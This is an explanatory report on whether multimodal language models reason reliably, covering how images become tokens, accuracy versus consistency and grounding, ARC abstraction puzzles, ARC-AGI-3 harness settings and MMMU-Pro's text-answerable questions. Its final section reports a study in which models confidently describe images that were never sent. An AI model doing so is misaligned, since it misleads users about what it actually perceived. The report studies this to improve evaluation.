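# Whether multimodal language models can reason reliably: what the conflicting benchmark results show

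## What multimodal models do with a picture, and what reliable reasoning would mean

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, and sometimes video or sound, as well as text. People ask these models questions about charts, scanned contracts, X-rays and engineering drawings. Researchers test the models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key or a grading rule, and the results conflict. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 89% on college-level questions with pictures, the top score in the *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Four months earlier, in *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had tested six leading models on ActiveVision, a set of visual tasks such as tracing a rope through a tangle. The best model got 10.6% right, while three people averaged 96.1%.

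Neither number is a mistake, and the explanation begins with what happens to a picture on its way into the model.

### From pixels to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. A picture must also be converted into vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, describes the usual method. Software cuts the image into small squares called patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and a learned formula turns each patch's pixels into one vector. A neural network called a visual encoder then revises each patch's vector based on all the others, so the vector for a patch with a bit of black line can also carry information about whether the line belongs to a letter or a rope. Vo calls the resulting vectors visual tokens.

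Many models then compress the encoder's outputs. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 in all. Gemma 3 then averages neighbouring patches, shrinking the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens, each covering a square 56 pixels wide. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL compresses less at this stage. It uses a small network to merge four encoder outputs into one token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), whereas Gemma 3 merges sixteen.

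The visual tokens join the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL, they simply go alongside the word vectors in the context, the sequence the language model works from. The order of image and text can matter a little. Anthropic's *Vision* guide advises users to put the image first because its Claude models work best that way.

From here on the model does what any language model does. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the context and repeats. With v for the visual tokens, q for the question and a₁, a₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is

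P(answer) = P(a₁ | v, q) × P(a₂ | v, q, a₁) × P(a₃ | v, q, a₁, a₂) × …

This formula does not require the answer to depend on v. If the question and the model's background knowledge already make one answer likely, the model can give that answer while making little use of the picture.

Images can also lose detail before the model processes them, because commercial services shrink large ones. OpenAI's *Images and vision* guide gives the example of a 1,800 by 2,400 pixel image, about the size of a page scanned at 200 dots per inch. It would need 4,275 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, but some of the company's models accept at most 1,536, so the service shrinks it to 1,056 by 1,408 pixels, about a third as many. Larger images lose more. In the example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel image is too big for GPT-5.6 at full detail, and the next setting down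 cuts it from 35,344 patches to 2,500. Anthropic also limits each image, to 1,568 visual tokens on its standard models and 4,784 on its high-resolution ones.

Reducing image detail can lower a model's accuracy substantially. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, ran 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions at two levels of image detail and reported the scores in *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 79.0% at the automatic setting and 65.2% when it received only a 512 by 512 version of each picture. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash lost just over two points at the lower level of detail. OpenRouter ran each test once, but with that many questions, a fourteen-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

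Zhang and colleagues point out that the encoder processes the image once, into a fixed sequence of tokens. A model without tools can still shift its attention among those tokens as it writes, so it may be able to do something like looking again, but it cannot go back to the image for more detail.

Some newer models drop the encoder and feed the patches straight into the language model. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained matched families of both designs. The versions without an encoder did worse on multimodal data at every size tested, though the gap narrowed with scale. By extrapolation, they would catch up at around 10²² arithmetic operations of training, roughly a thousandth of what a recent flagship model used. This would happen first on science and mathematics questions, and much later on reading text in images and describing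 photographs. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the science material is mostly text, symbols and simple diagrams, and once a model has extracted that content, it can do the rest in language. If so, a model can become very good at exam questions while remaining mediocre at perceiving images.

### What written steps and image tools add

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Each step goes into the context, so the model can build on written results instead of computing everything at once. Thinking mode is a setting in which a model trained to reason at length writes a chain of thought. Some developers let users switch it on or off, while the Qwen Team released Qwen3-VL in separate thinking and non-thinking versions.

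Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how much written steps help on a task with no picture. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common words, then a list of words whose numbers the models had to add up. Answering without written steps, even very large models could not handle more than six words with 80% accuracy. Thinking models from 2025 went much further: Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Written steps help a model carry out a long procedure, but they cannot restore a thin line that vanished when the service shrank the image.

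Tools can help a model see finer detail, up to a point. If a program cuts a region 224 pixels wide out of the 896-pixel Gemma image and enlarges it to full size, the model gets 256 new tokens for that region, each covering 14 original pixels across instead of 56. Code can also do some of the visual analysis itself. To count the fields in an aerial photograph, a model can write a script that separates light areas from dark ones, groups the touching pixels and returns the number of groups. The model then has to judge whether the script worked.

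### What counts as reasoning, and four parts of reliability

Suppose a bar chart shows a company's revenue in six successive years, and the task is to find the year with the largest rise. Someone doing this reads the bars, works out the five differences between successive years and picks the largest rise. This is multi-step reasoning, which means reaching an answer by combining several facts or inferences, each of which must be right. Misreading a bar is a perception error, while reading all the bars correctly but subtracting the wrong pair is an integration error.

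Sinha and colleagues define a reasoning task as one that requires planning the steps and then executing them. This definition fits tests of this kind because both abilities can be checked from outside, by varying the problem and comparing answers with the key. Some people use "reasoning" to mean something more, such as understanding, or grasping a rule that holds however long the problem gets. Shojaee and colleagues argued in 2025 that thinking models give only an "illusion of thinking", since they fail once a puzzle becomes long enough. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models in that experiment followed the correct plan for many steps before making a mistake, which suggests that their execution was at fault. Although scores cannot settle whether a model understands a chart, a person deciding whether to rely on it first needs to know what they can show, which is how often it gets charts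 right and under what conditions.

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. If a model correctly answers the same question about revenue for 80 of 100 charts, its accuracy is 80%. Accuracy does not measure three other things.

Consistency means giving the right answer every time the same or an equivalent question comes up. Two models can both score 80% on 100 charts and differ in consistency. Model A gets the same 80 charts right on every run, while model B has an 80% chance of getting each chart right on each run. Over five runs, A is right all five times on 80 charts and B on about 33. A user could learn which charts A gets wrong, but B could get any chart wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the model succeeds at a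 task. A would score 1 and B 0.36. A model that is wrong every time would also score 1, because the measure rewards only sameness, so it has to be read alongside accuracy.

Robustness is how well a model's accuracy holds up under changes that should not affect the answer, such as recolouring the bars or rewording the question. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy after the change by accuracy before it, so a model that falls from 80% to 60% when the bars change colour has a robustness of 0.75.

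Grounding is the dependence of the answer on what the image shows. The simplest check on the revenue question is to delete the chart and ask again. If the model still names the right year as often as before, the chart was not the source of its answers. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) used a milder check, replacing each image with a caption written by another model. On three established benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, a Qwen3-VL model's score fell by less than 6.4%. On VisReason, a new benchmark of everyday visual puzzles, it fell by 48%. That must be a relative drop, since even the best open model in the study got only 26.7% of VisReason right with the images in place. The small drop on the older benchmarks means that their questions rarely need more than a description. It does not mean that the model ignored the images, because a good caption carries much of what a picture shows.

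Rabanser and colleagues, who took their scheme from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, also include safety (a limit on how bad failures can get) and predictability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) phrases predictability as a question: "When the system is confident, is it correct". All these qualities can change independently of accuracy. Across 15 models working as agents on two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

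### How to read a benchmark score

A benchmark score depends first on the answer key and the grading rule. ActiveVision requires an exact match, so an answer of eleven gets no credit when the correct count is twelve. VisReason uses several rules. Another AI model grades the open-ended answers. When the task is to draw a box around an object, the box counts as correct if the area it shares with the correct box is more than half the total area the two boxes cover. The benchmark's makers chose that threshold after trials because it gave a reasonable spread of scores. A stricter threshold would have lowered every model's result.

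Scores also have to be compared with the chance level, the score that random guessing would get. The MMMU-Pro questions that OpenRouter used have ten options, so guessing yields about 10%, and a score of 10.6% there would be almost no better than guessing. ActiveVision mostly asks for counts or ordered lists, which are hard to guess correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% on it by answering nine of 85 questions correctly. With so few questions, the standard error is about three points, which makes the ranking of the lowest-scoring models uncertain but is too small to explain the gap to the human score.

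A human baseline is hard to interpret without knowing who was tested. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Artificial Analysis lists 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts who could search the web. A model that scored 50% would be above human level if compared with the non-experts, but below it if compared with the experts. People also don't always score close to 100%. They averaged 71.4% on VisReason, and 45.6% on its Sudoku puzzles.

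A score also applies only to one version of a model at one setting. The 89% on MMMU-Pro is for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached the same figure at medium effort. Progress between July and November doesn't explain the whole conflict, because GPT-5.5, the older model that scored 10.6% on ActiveVision at its highest effort setting, also scored 79.0% in OpenRouter's run of MMMU-Pro. Most of the gap between the MMMU-Pro and ActiveVision results comes from differences in the tasks.

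Giving a model tools can change its score more than upgrading to a new version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% of ActiveVision without tools and 50.6% as an agent that could crop the images and run code. Both figures are correct, but the first is more relevant to someone who plans to use the model in a plain chat window.

### How small error rates add up

The revenue question takes about ten readings and subtractions before the final comparison. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ. For ten steps, that is about 60% when p is 95% and about 90% when p is 99%. Sinha and colleagues solve this formula for the number of steps at which the chance of a flawless run drops below a chosen level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up. The last column below uses s = 50%.

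| Accuracy per step | Ten steps all right | Fifty steps all right | Steps until a flawless run is less likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 693 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it lets a model handle tasks ten times as long. A model can therefore do well on short questions and badly on long files. *LEAD* (2026) reports that language models in general show this pattern, with accuracy falling quickly over long sequences even when every step is simple.

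The formula rests on two assumptions, which Sinha and colleagues make only for illustration. One is that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Real errors often share a cause. If a model misreads the scale of the axis on 5% of charts, gets every step wrong on those, and makes no other mistakes, its accuracy per step is 95%. But it also answers 95% of the questions correctly, not the 60% the formula gives. Dependence can also lower accuracy, when one error makes later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The models made more new mistakes than they did with a clean record. Larger models had the same weakness. Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not, and held their accuracy at the hundredth turn even when every earlier total was wrong.

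The other assumption is that one error ruins the task. On the revenue chart, slightly misreading a bar may not change which rise is largest. A model can also catch its own mistakes. If it starts at 95% accuracy per step, and a check repairs four out of five errors without spoiling any correct step, its accuracy per step rises to 99%, and ten steps succeed 90% of the time instead of 60%. Checking work on a picture, though, also depends on perceiving the picture correctly. On one ActiveVision maze, a coding agent's script treated a shadowed hedge as an open path. The agent drew the resulting route over the image and inspected it, but still submitted the wrong answer.

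## Abstraction puzzles: the dispute over GPT-4 and what later models scored

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by August researchers had published opposite conclusions about whether it could reason. Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), a Microsoft team with early access, argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the breadth of human ability. In one test they asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in three rows of three, resting the laptop on the eggs, and then adding the bottle and the nail. This arrangement spreads the weight across the eggs, so the answer suggests some knowledge of how objects behave.

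In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) called the model "utterly incapable of reasoning". He gave it 21 problems, most of which he had made up, and judged that it solved none. In the simplest, Mable's heart rate was 75 at 9 a.m., her blood pressure was 120/80 at 7 p.m., and she died at 11 p.m. GPT-4 had to say whether she was alive at noon. It replied that it was impossible to say for certain, although it noted in the same answer that she was alive at both readings.

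A failure like this disproves the claim that GPT-4 can handle every easy deduction. It is much weaker evidence of how often the model fails, because GPT-4 can answer the same question differently on another run, as Arkoudas acknowledges. When he had it count 27 negation signs several times, its answers included 28, 50 and 54. Similarly, a single success like the egg answer shows that GPT-4 can solve that problem, but not whether it could solve a version with ten eggs or a round bottle.

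Arkoudas says he works with single examples because a newly invented problem cannot have been in the training data, and because reading the model's explanation can reveal that it reached a right answer for bad reasons. Both are good reasons, but 21 problems he chose himself cannot establish a failure rate. If he had drawn them at random from a large collection, 21 failures would put GPT-4's accuracy on that collection below about 13%, with 95% confidence. The Microsoft team also chose its own problems, and conceded that its approach was informal.

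Both sides also worked entirely in words. The version of GPT-4 that Microsoft tested could not take images, and Arkoudas typed out his problems.

### How an ARC puzzle works

A better test would set many problems in advance and present each idea in several forms, so that one lucky answer has little effect on the score. Researchers already had suitable problems in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), a set of 1,000 handmade puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

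Here is a tiny puzzle of this kind, with each colour written as a number and 0 for an empty cell:

```
            Before     After
Example 1   0 2 0      0 2 0
            0 0 0      0 0 0
            0 0 7      0 0 0

Example 2   4 0 0      4 0 0
            0 0 0      0 0 0
            0 8 0      0 0 0

Test        0 0 6      ?
            0 0 0
            3 0 0
```

The obvious rule is to keep the upper object and delete the lower one, which leaves the 6. Other rules also fit both examples. "Keep the colour with the lower number" leaves the 3, which is wrong. "Empty the bottom row" gives the right grid here, but would fail on a puzzle where the lower object was in the middle row. So a correct grid does not show which rule the solver used. The format also limits which rules are possible, since someone looking at coloured squares could not use the colour numbers.

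### ConceptARC, in text and in pictures

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), by Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, introduced a simpler set of these puzzles. The set has 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". People solved 91% of them and GPT-4 at most 25%. Two obvious objections to this comparison were that GPT-4's instructions were very brief and that it received the grids as text while people saw pictures.

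*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) tested both objections. GPT-4 received fuller instructions, a solved example and three guesses per puzzle, the same number people had, and its score rose to 33%. Its results varied by concept, from 13% on extracting objects to about 60% on telling top from bottom, while people scored at least 83% on every concept.

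To make the comparison with people fairer, Mitchell and colleagues also tested GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on pictures of the puzzles like those people saw. They used the 48 easiest puzzles, which the original study had used to check that its participants were paying attention. People solved 95% of them, GPT-4 solved 69% from text, and GPT-4V solved 25% from images, even though it was allowed the easier task of describing its answers in words. The researchers allowed this because GPT-4V could not reliably turn a picture of a grid into numbers.

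However, the grading depended only on whether GPT-4V described the right grid, regardless of whether it found the right rule.

### What rule did the model use?

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave all 480 ConceptARC puzzles to three thinking models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model for an answer grid and a statement of the rule, and graded both. They sorted the rules into those the puzzle's designers intended, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit.

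| Puzzles | People | Model, text grids | Model, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues: 48 easiest, up to three guesses | 95% | GPT-4: 69% | GPT-4V: 25% |
| Beger and colleagues: all 480, one guess | 73% | o3: 77.1% | o3: 5.6% |

The human score of 73% comes from the same study as the earlier 91%, but counts only people's first guesses. On that basis, o3 did slightly better than people when it received the puzzles as text. With images, o3 and the other two models each scored about 5%. Letting o3 run Python code, which it often used to analyse the picture, raised its image score to 29.2%.

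The written rules make the text scores look less impressive. In one puzzle the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and o3 gave that rule. Claude's rule was to take the colours that occur least often, sort them by number and return the second smallest, which happened to produce the correct grid. Across the text puzzles, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain, because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. Nobody has tested whether people given grids of numbers would take the same shortcuts.

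With images, by contrast, the models' scores understate how often they found the intended rule. When it could use Python, o3 stated the rule on 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid on only 29.2%. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, and a grid with one row too many is wrong even if the rule is right. Still, 40% is a poor result on puzzles designed to be easy.

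Beger and colleagues also ran 48 of the text puzzles three times. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the rule a model gave for a puzzle fell into the same category on all three runs in only about 55% of cases. A rule quoted from a single run, like Claude's above, therefore does not show how a model always handles that puzzle.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are now saturated

Models that reason at length had already raised scores sharply on Chollet's original puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. A preview of o3 reached 88% at its higher effort setting in late 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the originals.

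In September 2026, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, listed scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already scored 97.5% and 92.5%. Both benchmarks are therefore saturated, meaning the best models score too high for the tests to separate them.

How these scores compare with human scores depends on which people were tested. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but Beger and colleagues cite a study in which people averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set. GPT-6 Astra scored about as well as the two testers and far above the average in that study.

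Some of the gain may come from training on similar puzzles. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on its third benchmark, the ARC Prize Foundation says it believes that leading models have been trained on many such puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. This would be easy to do because a program can check the answers. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those are the right colours for ARC's numbers, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC or colours, so the model had clearly been exposed to the format before. How much that raised its score is unknown.

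### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Without instructions, the player has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan a way through a series of levels that get harder. The designers kept out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games.

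The score depends on whether the model finishes each level and how many actions it takes. If people typically need h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%, so it is hard to get a good score by trying everything. Later levels count for more in the overall score.

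When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. A little later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% by July. OpenAI's September launch page reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, but according to a footnote, that run used different settings.

OpenAI had explained the settings two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A model plays through a harness, the software that sends it each frame of the game and passes back its moves. The foundation's standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only its moves and short notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds at most 42 frames. Some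 levels take people about 50 actions, so a model could lose the start of a level before reaching the end. OpenAI's version keeps the reasoning and summarises old material instead of deleting it.

| Model and effort | Games | Standard harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | Semi-private | 35.2% | 96.7% |

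ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's tests of GPT-6 Astra with both the standard harness and OpenAI's settings. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. With OpenAI's settings, it scored above 96% at all six effort levels tested, including 99.9% at high effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still an eightfold increase in about two months. For comparing Astra with people, though, the higher figure seems more appropriate, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Chollet accepts different settings if testers report them and the cost clearly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

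The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished. With OpenAI's settings and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is a real advantage over typical players, because the median excludes people who got stuck. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

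The human baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded lucky early choices, so the foundation loosened the baseline in April 2026. ARC Prize also says the result does not show that Astra is AGI, since the games are small and have fixed rules and goals.

### The models were reading text

None of these ARC scores measure how well a model understands a picture. For ARC-AGI-1 and 2, the standard method turns each grid into rows of numbers, and ARC Prize lets models that cannot accept images take the tests. For ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI states that each action returns only a text version of the new frame. The two settings OpenAI changed affect the model's memory, not the format of the frames.

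A text grid gives the model the exact colour of every cell, whereas compressing or shrinking a picture can lose detail. The model still has to identify which cells form an object, which takes some spatial reasoning.

The foundation's technical report argues that perception does not limit models' scores on ARC-AGI-3. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with the standard harness and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had tailored to a few public games. Since the model could win with the right strategy, it must have been able to read the frames. This is convincing for frames in that format, but it doesn't show whether models can read photographs or scanned charts.

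Pictures can still be useful alongside text. ARC Prize describes a competition entry by Tufa Labs that gives its model a rendered image of the board, the text grid and a tool for zooming in, and lets it choose between them. The team credits its gains to using several formats and to better underlying models. That is some evidence that images help, but this model can check every cell in the text grid, and an uploaded X-ray has no equivalent text to check.

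Beger and colleagues' comparison is still the best evidence on how models handle these puzzles when they are shown as pictures. In it, o3 scored 77.1% on text grids but only 5.6% on pictures. The comparison used models from 2025, and newer models' scores on text grids cannot show how much of that gap has closed.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Critics also blamed the test format in a dispute over puzzles without pictures. In June 2025 Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles that can be made longer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

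Models without thinking mode did as well as or better than thinking models on the smallest puzzles. Thinking models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. Near the point of collapse, the thinking models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct algorithm did not prevent the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a basic limit in their reasoning.

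Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. He showed that models had lost points on some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution, because six or more pairs of people cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. He also argued that listing every Hanoi move used up the models' output limit. When he asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one that worked.

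The study was clearly wrong to include unsolvable puzzles. The output limit explains only some of the failures. At roughly ten tokens per move, 15 disks would need about 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed. But models were already failing at eight disks, which need only about 2,600 tokens, and at ten, which need about 10,000. The program is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the standard solution appears in many textbooks and a model could have memorized it.

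Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then reran two of the puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only solvable river crossings, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight disks, even when they could give the moves a few at a time.

This pattern fits Sinha and colleagues' explanation that small execution errors add up better than it fits a sudden loss of reasoning. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete five disks without a mistake in 73% of attempts, eight disks in 8% and ten disks almost never.

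This explanation doesn't easily account for one of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves on a ten-disk tower, but it went wrong after about four moves in a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen few examples of the river crossing in training. If so, familiarity partly explains its success on the much longer tower puzzle.

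## College-level questions with pictures, and the same questions with the pictures removed

MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning) is an exam whose questions come with images, whereas the ARC scores came from grids presented as text. It has about 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. The images include charts, maps, diagrams and chemical structures, and a typical question has four possible answers.

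One question shows a cartoon in which a standing figure represents the Grange, and asks which group supported the Grange most strongly. The options are western farmers, urban immigrants, wealthy industrialists and middle-class managers. Anyone who knows that the Grange was an American farmers' organization can pick western farmers without looking at the cartoon. Llama 3 70B, a language model that cannot accept images, picked western farmers.

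Another question shows a virus infecting a bacterium in five stages, lettered A to E, and asks for the name of each stage. Llama answered correctly without the picture. It replied that it could not see the image, then chose the option that lists the stages in the order they occur, which is also the order of the letters in the figure. The letters could have been in any order, so the question should have required the picture.

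Both examples come from Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, who built a harder version of the exam to close off such shortcuts.

### How MMMU-Pro made the exam harder

The team first looked for questions that could be answered without their pictures. Four language models without image input tried the MMMU questions ten times each, and had to give an answer even if they responded that an image was missing. The team discarded a question if at least three of the four models got it right on more than half of their attempts. From the rest it drew 1,800 questions, 60 per subject. Reviewers later dropped 70 of these because they had no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730.

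The second change raised the number of options from four to ten on most questions. GPT-4o proposed the extra wrong answers, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people checked the results in two rounds. Finally, annotators took a photo or screenshot of each question displayed on a screen, so the model had to read the text from the image. The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the ten-option score and the score on these images. Some testers run only one of the two versions, and others run the 1,730 questions with their original four options.

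| | Original MMMU | MMMU-Pro, four options | MMMU-Pro, ten options | MMMU-Pro, question inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.1% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 69.1% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| People, lowest | 76.2% | 75.4% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| People, highest | 88.6% | 88.6% | 85.4% | 85.4% |

Yue and colleagues estimated the human MMMU-Pro scores in the table from students' answers to the original MMMU. For that test, 90 college seniors, three per subject, each answered 30 questions in their own field, with textbooks but without the internet. Yue and colleagues kept the result where a student had written out a solution, and otherwise replaced the student's choice with a random pick from the ten options. They also assumed that people would do equally well when the question was inside the picture.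 These shortcuts are reasonable, but the "human expert" scores on MMMU leaderboards come from undergraduates with textbooks, not practising doctors or engineers.

### From 56% to about 89%

GPT-4V scored about 56% on the original MMMU in late 2023. Later scores are hard to compare with that one because testers switched to different versions of MMMU-Pro. The longest series of scores on a single version is Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* leaderboard, which uses four answer options. GPT-4o scored 64.0% on it, OpenAI's first thinking model, o1, scored 77.4%, GPT-5 scored 81.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 88.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.6% in September 2026, two points above the best human result.

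By then the top dozen models were within three points of each other, and each score was uncertain by about one point. Vals AI judged the benchmark saturated and stopped running it on new models. Artificial Analysis still runs it but does not state which version it uses. Its November ranking had GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89%. The version can affect a score more than the choice of model does. GPT-5.5 scored 88.3% with four options at Vals AI but 79.0% with ten options in OpenRouter's test, though the two testers' other settings also differed. On either version, 89% is at or slightly above the top of the human range.

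### Errors in the answer keys

When scores are this high, the questions that models still get wrong may not have correct answers. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) audited 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, including MMMU and MMMU-Pro. They first set aside questions that models could answer without the image and questions that nearly every model got right. Among the 8,831 left, they used simple rules to flag suspicious questions, such as those that all twelve test models got wrong. Five models then reviewed each flagged question in two rounds, and human experts checked the ones the models rejected. The experts confirmed that 1,569 were faulty, or 18% of the 8,831.

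Some of these had a wrong answer in the key. Others were ambiguous or had grading rules that could reject a correct answer, for instance because of rounding. The 18% applies only to hard questions, where faults are more common because a question looks hard when correct answers are marked wrong. The faulty questions found make up 7% of all 23,250, which is a minimum because nobody searched the easy ones for faults.

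DatologyAI's *DatBench* (2026) gives a much higher figure for MMMU-Pro alone, discarding 24.3% of it as mislabelled, ambiguous or too blurry. It used a stricter method, in which GPT-5.2 checked any question that all 27 small models had failed, and the company discarded those that seemed doubtful. The company concedes that GPT-5.2 might misclassify valid specialist reasoning as an error.

Current scores show that well below 24% of the answer keys must be wrong. A model that answers correctly loses the point whenever the key is wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 missed only 9.4% of the four-option questions, so at most about 9% of the keys can be wrong, unless the model reproduces the key's mistakes. It might do that if it had memorized the key or shared the question writer's misconception. Ambiguous questions could be more common, since a model can still guess which answer the writer intended. Faulty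 questions could account for much of what the best models still get wrong, and a lead of a point or two near the top means very little.

### Confident answers about images that were not there

MMMU-Pro's filter relied on language models from 2024, and it kept questions that only one or two of them could answer from the text alone. Later models know more, so they may be able to answer more of the remaining questions this way. An image-removed test, which repeats the questions without the images, can check this.

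*Mirage*, a Stanford study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), ran this check on leading models. It first tested the simpler question of whether a model would detect that an image was missing. The test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, such as what kind of tissue a slide shows or what a licence plate says. The researchers sent each question as text only. If a model confidently described the absent picture, they called the response a mirage.

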